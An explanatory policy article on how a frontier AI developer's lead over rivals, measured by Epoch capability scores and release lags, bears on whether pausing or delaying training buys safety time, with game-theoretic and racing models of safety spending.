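# How rivals' expected progress affects decisions to pause or delay frontier AI

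## Why a developer's decision to slow down depends on its rivals

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026, the American frontier developers are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's xAI. Several Chinese companies are some months behind. A developer considering a slowdown, usually to give safety research time to catch up, has to guess what its rivals will do in the meantime. If a rival is only a few weeks behind, slowing down may change little except who leads. Developers often give this as their reason for carrying on. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone.

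### What a developer can slow, and with whom

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Once a model is finished, its developer can use it internally, especially for research on the next model. The developer decides separately whether to release the model to customers, and may choose a restricted release, which gives access only to selected users.

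A company can slow one of these activities while the others continue, so its choice of which to slow matters a good deal. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since other research continued. Limits on internal use seem to cause longer delays. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier-advancing model to improve the capabilities of later ones (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such waits and found that a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability,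 by about 37 days, and a 60-day wait by about 126. These delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these delay estimates come from the same group's speculative model of AI progress, so the ranking of the measures is more trustworthy than the number of days.

Holding back a model's release doesn't slow the developer's own research, but it does prevent weaker rivals from training their models on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

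A pause is a temporary, complete stop to a stated activity. A delay postpones the start or release of a particular model while other work continues. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

Restraint is unilateral when one developer slows down whatever the others do, conditional when it slows down only if they do too, and coordinated when several follow a shared rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), combined unilateral and coordinated restraint. He committed Anthropic alone to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, then proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and finally that governments seek a global arrangement. Anthropic had made a conditional offer some months earlier, writing in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*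 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Under American competition law, developers take more legal risk by agreeing to pause together than by pausing alone. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, so a company that pauses on its own initiative runs little legal risk. A formal pact among competitors to stop developing products looks like a limit on output, which courts ordinarily condemn without hearing the justification. Separate contracts with a common auditor, who would run tests and trigger pauses, would be easier to defend but still risky. Pausing alone, though legally safest, also leaves a developer most exposed to competition.

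### The argument from competition

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a short version of the argument when the company overhauled its safety policy. As Fortune (2026) reported, he said the company felt that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors pressed ahead. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, applied the same reasoning to countries in September 2026, in a remark quoted by the Center for American Progress, a think tank: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Spelled out, the argument runs:

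1. Rivals will soon reach the capability in question, whether or not the leading developer stops.
2. They will be no safer with it than the leader would have been.
3. A developer at the front has influence over how others build and govern AI, and it loses that influence if it falls behind.
4. Therefore stopping buys little time, brings no gain in safety when the capability arrives, and costs influence.

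Premise 1 is false if the leader is far ahead, if its rivals stop as well, or if their speed depends on the leader's progress. For example, a company that learns by distilling or stealing the leader's models cannot improve as quickly once the leader stops making better ones.

Premise 2 is a comparison that each developer tends to make in its own favour. Felstead notes that every company might think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, but they cannot all be right. The premise is false for any developer whose nearest rival is more careful, and it can also fail if the extra months produce safety methods that the rival then adopts. The race also affects how careful a developer is. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition weakens a company's incentive to develop responsibly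 by strengthening its incentive to develop quickly. A company that stays in the race because it is careful may therefore become less careful.

Premise 3 has a national version and a commercial one. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and can shape the rules and norms that govern it. For companies, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which a developer adopts a responsible practice, recruits and customers come to prefer that developer because of it, and other companies copy the practice. Amodei thinks this works best for the leader but still works to some extent for a company that is behind, so by his account a developer that falls behind loses only some of its influence. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

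The premise also fails if coming first is worth little. Askell and colleagues point out that a company entering a market late can use the front-runner's research, knows more about what customers want and faces clearer regulation. The usual reply is that AI is a special case because the winner may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough for world domination. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a small lead would be enough. Such an advantage might require AI many steps ahead of a competitor's, and competitors can close the gap by theft, distillation or sabotage. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that AI development has no clear finish line, and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. However, Askell and colleagues observe that companies in a perpetual race still want to stay ahead,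 especially when the gap is small.

People who make this argument also accept that it has a limit. Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### The arithmetic of a lead

How much time a stop buys is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *L* be the leader's lead over its nearest rival, in months, and let *D* be the length of its stop. Count time from the date on which the leader would have reached the next capability had it carried on. If it stops, it arrives in month *D*. A rival that takes no notice arrives in month *L*, as it would have anyway. The first arrival therefore moves by at most the smaller of the two:

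delay ≤ min(*D*, *L*)

With a lead of three months, the cases look like this:

| Length of stop | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | First arrival moves by | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 0 | Month 3 | 0 months | Leader, by 3 months |
| 2 months | Month 2 | Month 3 | 2 months | Leader, by 1 month |
| 12 months | Month 12 | Month 3 | 3 months | Rival, by 9 months |

Until a stop has lasted as long as the leader's lead, *L*, each month of it delays frontier AI by a month and shortens the lead by a month. Stopping for longer than *L* adds no further delay, and the leader keeps falling behind. Competition is therefore a much stronger argument against a one-year stop than against a two-month stop, which the leader can finish while still ahead. The formula gives the maximum delay, because a stop may cover only part of the work. For example, pausing pretraining for six weeks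 delays progress much less than pausing research for six weeks.

The relevant rival is the nearest one that keeps going. In a November passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stops alone therefore usually has at most a few months before a rival catches up. If all the American companies stop together, they usually have at most 6 to 12 months. Neither lead allows much time to reduce risk. Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The main practical argument for coordination is that it increases *L* by getting the nearest rivals to stop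 too.

A rival might slow down when the developer ahead of it stops, because it has less to copy or less to chase. The example above leaves this out. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, put the raw American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months, but estimated that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. The reason is that much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. In the example, a rival that drops to half speed needs six months to cover the three-month gap, so the twelve-month stop gains six months instead of three. The one-year estimate is a judgement about a rival that copies a lot. A company that is a few weeks behind and relies on its own research would presumably slow much less.

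A rival might also speed up because it can now win. If it had been discouraged by how far behind it was, a stop by the leader would give it a reason to try again. At one and a half times its old speed, it covers the same gap in two months, so the two-month stop ends in a tie and the twelve-month stop gains only two months. Economists have long studied both laggards who become discouraged and laggards who leapfrog the leader, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026) cite some of this work in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Their own model allows for both mutual racing and mutual restraint.

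### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether restraint can last depends on what each developer would do if it knew the other was holding back. Game theory has two standard models of this choice. In the tables below, each developer prefers outcomes with higher numbers, and only the order of the numbers matters unless the text says otherwise.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the better-known model to AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these payoffs to represent the view that nations must race:

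| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both held back.

The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The difference lies in the reward for racing against a rival that holds back:

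| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 2 |
| **A races** | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Now A does best to restrain if B restrains and to race if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects of the other. If *p* is the probability that B restrains, restraint gives A an average of 3*p*, and racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is better when *p* is above one half. Every stag hunt has such a threshold, but its value depends on the payoffs, which are invented here.

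The two games call for different remedies. In a stag hunt, credible evidence that a rival has stopped is enough to make a developer stop too, so the remedy is mainly verification, and a conditional offer is a sensible opening move. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, such evidence does not help, because a developer gains by racing even when it knows its rival has stopped. Stopping then requires penalties, or repeated dealings in which cheating leads to later retaliation. Anthropic's June essay contains elements of both games. The company's offer to slow down if others verifiably do so fits a stag hunt. But the company also calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues could inherit the lead, which is the temptation in a prisoner's dilemma.

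Which of the two games applies depends on how much a developer gains by racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring domination. Racing alone then pays the same as mutual restraint, which is exactly the border between the two games. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is strictly correct, but with those payoffs racing is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if there is any chance that the other side races. Their case against racing therefore also needs their argument that the opponent's choice is not fixed. They argue that a country that races convinces others that they must race too, so believing there is a race can start one.

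Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Four of them correspond to cells in these tables: a large shared gain from cooperation, a small loss for a developer that holds back when others don't, a small gain from racing while others hold back, and a large shared loss if everyone races. The fifth, trust, corresponds to *p*.

Past behaviour does not show whether developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter calling on all developers to halt their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company stopped. Felstead attributes this to companies' lack of confidence that the others would follow, which is how cooperation fails in a stag hunt. But companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also have ignored the letter,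 even if they had been confident that the others would stop.

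## How quickly rivals catch up

A developer that stops alone gains at most its lead, *L*, over the nearest rival that carries on. Estimates of that lead run from about a week to 14 months. They differ partly because the rival may be another American company, a Chinese developer, or whoever has published the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). The estimates also use different measures of capability, and nearly all cover only released models.

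### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Many of the estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of nearly 40 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It is produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Different models take different tests, so Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is from the models that took several benchmarks, then fits one score to each model. The scale is arbitrary, as Globaia explains beside its chart of the data. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

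In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, Epoch AI calculates, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the current rate a point is worth about 26 days of progress, which gives a rough conversion:

lead in months ≈ (gap in points ÷ 14) × 12

Many of the gaps between companies are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90 per cent range from 159.3 to 165.8, equivalent to more than five months of progress. Comparing two models directly can give a firmer answer. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate a 72 per cent probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99 per cent probability that it is more capable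 than Claude Fable 5.1.

### Between leading US companies

Epoch AI publishes dated scores that show how long each record stood before a rival matched it. For every record from August 2025 to April 2026, the table lists the first model from another American company and the first from a Chinese company to score at least as high. Lags are in months between release dates, and the data end in mid-August 2026.

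| Record | Released | Score | Next US company | Lag | First Chinese developer | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | Google | 3.4 | Z.ai | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | Oct 2025 | 150.3 | Google | 1.4 | Z.ai | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Nov 2025 | 153.1 | OpenAI | 0.8 | Alibaba | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | Anthropic | 4.1 | Moonshot | 7.1 |
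| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | Feb 2026 | 156.2 | Anthropic | 3.7 | Moonshot | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | Mar 2026 | 158.6 | Anthropic | 3.2 | None yet | Over 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | Apr 2026 | 161.7 | Anthropic | 1.5 | None yet | Over 3.7 |

Another American company matched each record within about three weeks to four months, with an average of 2.6 months. These lags depend heavily on how close a score must be to count as a match. Claude Opus 4.6 came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5.2 Pro after eight weeks. If that counts as a match, the American lag for GPT-5.2 Pro falls from 4.1 months to 1.8.

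The leaders have since drawn closer. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Some American companies are further behind. In August, the best models from xAI and Meta scored roughly what the leading models had scored six months earlier.

A single score also hides differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split the index by subject. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first across 11 professional fields but judged it bad at software engineering. If the worry is that a rival will automate AI research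 first, its software engineering score may be a better guide than its overall score.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored 174, and the previous best was GPT-6 Astra's 169. The conversion gives:

(174 − 169) ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

The lead looks slightly larger when measured against the trend Epoch fitted in September, which predicted about 168 for that week and would not reach 174 until April 2027. On these figures, Anthropic could have stopped for four months and still been level with its nearest rival.

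By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly the same score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) calls them the two models that top the index. The four-month lead had lasted eight days. OpenAI must have had GPT-6.2 Astra almost ready when Anthropic released its own model, because it did not do four months of work in eight days. A rival has usually been working on its next model for months when it falls behind, but the conversion assumes that it starts from its last public model that day and then advances at the average rate.

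Some of the five points may also have been noise. Astra's score was 166 when Lee wrote and 169 by November. Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift earlier scores by a few points each time. A three-point revision corresponds to two and a half months, more than half of Fable 5.2's apparent lead.

### Models that rivals have not released

Developers finish models before they release them, and the interval varies. Epoch AI dates the publication of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, 117 days later. It lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased. Epoch notes that developers hold models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its index can score only models with enough public results.

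Let *h* be the time for which a company keeps a finished model to itself. Then:

public gap = true lead + *h*(rival) − *h*(leader)

The public gap equals the true lead only if both companies wait equally long before releasing their models. GPT-6.2 Astra was found to have caught up with Fable 5.2 eight days after Fable 5.2 came out. If OpenAI had held its model two months longer than Anthropic held Fable 5.2, OpenAI was about seven weeks ahead. If Anthropic had held its model two months longer, Anthropic was about ten weeks ahead. The two-month figures are hypothetical, but the o3 interval shows that waits this long are realistic, and they are as long as the leads being measured. The public record therefore doesn't show which company was ahead.

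When companies differ in caution, the bias makes a developer that tests its models for longer before release look further behind than it is, and one that releases at once look further ahead.

Unreleased models matter most to a decision about pausing, because a developer can use them in its research on the next generation. Each company knows its own unreleased models but can only guess at its rivals'. Hidden progress also changes how rivals behave in formal models of racing.

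### Between US and Chinese developers

Epoch AI found, using data up to about the end of 2025, that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. This is consistent with the table above, in which Chinese developers took 5.3 to 8 months to match the five records they had matched by August 2026.

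Experts have given similar estimates. Amodei estimated 6 to 12 months, and the AI Futures Project estimated 4 to 8. Experts can consider things that no benchmark measures, and Amodei knows about at least one company's unreleased models. But he also runs a company that has an interest in how large the gap appears.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, and placed it level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder, which reported the test, suspected a political agenda and pointed to independent measurements in which the gap stayed roughly constant. Epoch's index supports CAISI's estimate for this one model: DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2, and GPT-5 had reached 150 eight and a half months before. But Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot had released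 four days earlier, scored 151.0, a level that the frontier had passed only five months before. Choosing one Chinese company instead of another changes the estimate by more than three months.

Developers' own figures are even less reliable. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. By that count K3 looks level with OpenAI's Sol, but on the Epoch index it is nearly 4 points (about three months) behind Sol and 5 points (about four and a half months) behind Fable 5. SPAR (2026), a small research project, found that developers' reported scores were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between Chinese and US developers. It also found that the gap between the two countries'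 models varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

National averages can mislead about which company is the nearest rival. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than any model from xAI or Meta and about the same as Google's best model. Judging by public models alone, if OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped that month, Moonshot would have been about as close behind them as Google.

### Between closed and open-weight models

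*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first had at least the same score to when the open model's weights became public. He used the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Most earlier flagship releases were two to six months behind, including Llama 3.1 405B (71 days), DeepSeek-R1 (130 days) and Kimi K3 (95 days).

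By 3 December the estimated lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro had risen to 93 days, though the model had not changed. The lag grows by a day every day between releases and drops when the next open-weight model appears. An estimate made on release day therefore shows the lag at its lowest.

Looking back from a new release also measures something different from what a leader wants to know, which is how long rivals will take to reach its present level. When Kimi K3 appeared, the frontier had first passed its score on the Epoch index four and a half months earlier. But no Chinese model had matched GPT-5.2 Pro's score for seven months, until K3 comfortably beat it. The seven-month figure corresponds to *L*.

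Epoch AI averages the gap over the whole cycle. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The test is generous, because an open-weight model counts as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of resampled datasets. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points, or nearly seven months using the conversion above.

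Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compared models by the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. It fitted trends to data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. In that fit, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones, so the gap would close if both trends continued. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found a lag of only about 2 to 3.5 months for recent releases.

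Lags are mostly longer on harder or less familiar tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured hacking skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that open models were 4 to 7 months behind on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In a case that attracted much attention, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found an open-weight model with hacking skills like those of Claude Mythos Preview about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

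The pattern probably arises because developers tune their models to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot download. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. If the private benchmarks are more accurate, the usual estimates are about four months too short. Epoch acknowledges that its own figure probably understates the gap, both for this reason and because closed developers do not release some of their best models.

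The open-weight lag measures the time until anyone can run a capability, including people who would ignore a pause, after which the developer cannot take it back. The lag of the company behind the model is slightly shorter. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, before it published the weights, and presumably had the model in-house before that.

### How capabilities spread

Capability diffusion is the spread of a capability from the first developer to others. The most direct evidence of its strength is how little computing power followers need. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and, more speculatively, that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 was released less than six months after GPT-5 and scored less than two points lower, with about one eleventh of the computation. The comparison leaves out experiments before the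 final training run and doesn't show how much Moonshot worked out for itself and how much it borrowed.

The top American companies are probably close mostly because they make similar discoveries independently. Nobody can copy a flagship model in eight days, so OpenAI and Anthropic must have been making similar progress in parallel. A release can also speed up rivals' own research just by showing that an approach works. DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning models 130 days after they appeared, although OpenAI had not published its training method.

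Publication spreads methods, and followers publish too. In 2026 Moonshot described a new way of connecting a network's layers that matched a standard design with 20 per cent less training computation. Leaders can adopt such an improvement as easily as anyone else, so a follower's open publication does not necessarily narrow the gap. What is published can also be incomplete. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open-weight releases came with a full account of its training data.

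Staff who change employers carry knowledge that never appears in papers, including which experiments failed. California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Such moves should shorten lags among American companies more than lags between countries. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because outsiders can't see what a new employee contributes.

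Distillation requires access to the stronger model, and the best available indication of its importance is indirect. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American progress halted, China would take about a year to close its gap of 4 to 8 months. This implies that Chinese developers on their own would advance at between one third and two thirds of their present speed. The project attributes the difference to distillation and American algorithms together, without separating their effects.

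A rival that stole a model's weights would cut its lag on that model to zero, and if the model were unreleased, the rival would have it before the public did. Weights have leaked before, as in March 2023, when someone posted those of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. How often rivals steal frontier models is unknown, because successful thieves have good reason to keep quiet. A thief would not get the staff, data and chips that produced the model, so may still be slow to build the next one.

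### Access to chips

The United States has its largest advantage in chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. This sevenfold difference has produced a lag of only about half a year, which again suggests that followers can manage with much less computing power.

Chinese companies have also had more computing power than they have imported, because they could rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to restrict this by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten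 Chinese AI model development*, cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

The effect on Moonshot's lag depends on how much each release improves. Suppose Moonshot releases a model every *T* months and is *c* months behind on the day of a release. Its lag then grows to *c* + *T* just before the next release, and averages *c* + *T*/2. If *T* rises from 6 to 12 and each new model improves enough to make up for the longer wait, the average lag grows by three months. If each model improves only as much as before, Moonshot progresses at half its previous rate and falls another six months behind every year. Computing power limits research as well as final training, so something closer to the second case seems more likely. However, the report concerns a complete loss of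 access, while the rule only requires licences. A company that wants the rule relaxed also has a motive to describe the damage as severe.

### How the leader affects its rivals' lag

A leader's releases give followers outputs to train on and a stronger assistant for their own engineers. Followers can't start copying a model until it is released. If a developer keeps a finished model private for *h* months, and a rival that relies wholly on copying needs *k* months to distil it and release the result, that rival is at least *h* + *k* months behind. Holding a model back for three months therefore adds three months to that rival's lag, but it delays a rival that makes its own discoveries much less.

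Faster progress at the frontier can also shorten a lead in time. A lead of 5 points amounted to ten months when the frontier advanced 6 points a year, the rate before reasoning models, but amounts to only about four months at 14 points a year. If followers keep pace as progress speeds up further, the leader will have fewer months to pause, even though its capability lead is as large as before.

Rivals may fall behind if AI systems take over more of the research. A developer could then use its strongest unreleased model to build the next one, and rivals would have nothing comparable. Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend and that AI's contributions to AI research could accelerate progress, but they treat the score as just one data point.

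Customers also give developers an advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by continuously training models on user feedback, and stresses that further investment depends on revenue. A developer that withholds its best model slows the rivals that copy it, but also loses some of the feedback and revenue that would help it stay ahead.

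## How competition changes spending on safety

A developer cannot use the same staff time and computing power both for safety research and for making its models more capable. A close rival can therefore affect how carefully a developer works, as well as whether it pauses. Most formal models predict that competition lowers spending on safety, but several have exceptions that matter for policy. There is little direct evidence from AI companies.

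### The first formal model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

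A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. Skimping on precautions often decides who wins the race when *µ* is small, but rarely does when *µ* is large, because the teams then differ a lot in capability.

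Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both choose the same *s*, so each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the expected gain is *ε* × *se*/*µ*.
- The half of races that it would have won anyway become more dangerous by *ε*, so the expected loss is *ε*/2.

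The teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss:

*se*/*µ* = 1/2, so *s* = *µ*/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1

With *µ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, both teams choose *s* = 0.5 and the probability of disaster is 50 per cent. Halving *e* raises *s* to 1 and removes the risk. Halving *µ* instead lowers *s* to 0.25 and raises the risk to 75 per cent.

The teams in this example know the danger, and for them no outcome is worse than disaster. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double from 0.25 to 0.5. But each would then gain by cutting its own safety a little, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

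### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues compared that case with two others. In one, each team knows only its own capability, *x*. With two teams, each chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), so weaker teams take more risk.

In the third case, everyone's capability is public. Let *Δ* be the leader's advantage in capability and *s* its level of safety. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity. The runner-up therefore gives up if *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and an advantage of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80 per cent. With an advantage of 0.6, the probability of disaster is 40 per cent.

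Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Importance of skill (*µ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. When skill matters and enmity is high, teams that know both capabilities create more risk than teams that know only their own. If teams know only their own capability, the winner takes risks with safety only when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. If capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take risks when their capabilities are close. In the last row, where enmity is low and differences in skill are small,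 public information is safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

The leading American developers publish test scores with each release and are often only weeks apart, which is where the public version of the model puts the most risk. However, the model assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allowed for luck. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of beating a rival is

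P(*i* wins) = e^(*m k*ᵢ) / (e^(*m k*ᵢ) + e^(*m k*ⱼ))

(Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity.) The number *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. An advantage of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 98 per cent chance when *m* is 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change the winner. Rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut back on safety when they learn they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6 in the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot. Below that, public information is safer than private information.

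The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can do harm. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own, then learned in 1961 that the Soviets had only 4, compared with its own 40.

The theory therefore gives no general answer on whether AI developers should reveal their progress. A lead of a few weeks is decisive if rivals can never catch the first company to automate AI research, but it matters much less if companies keep overtaking each other, as they did several times between August 2025 and April 2026. Both models assume one race with one winner, which fits the first case better.

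### More competitors

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster in the Armstrong model. When nobody knows any team's capability, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*). With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent. More teams also always raise the risk when capabilities are public. They can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At *µ* = 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak and so less likely to take risks.

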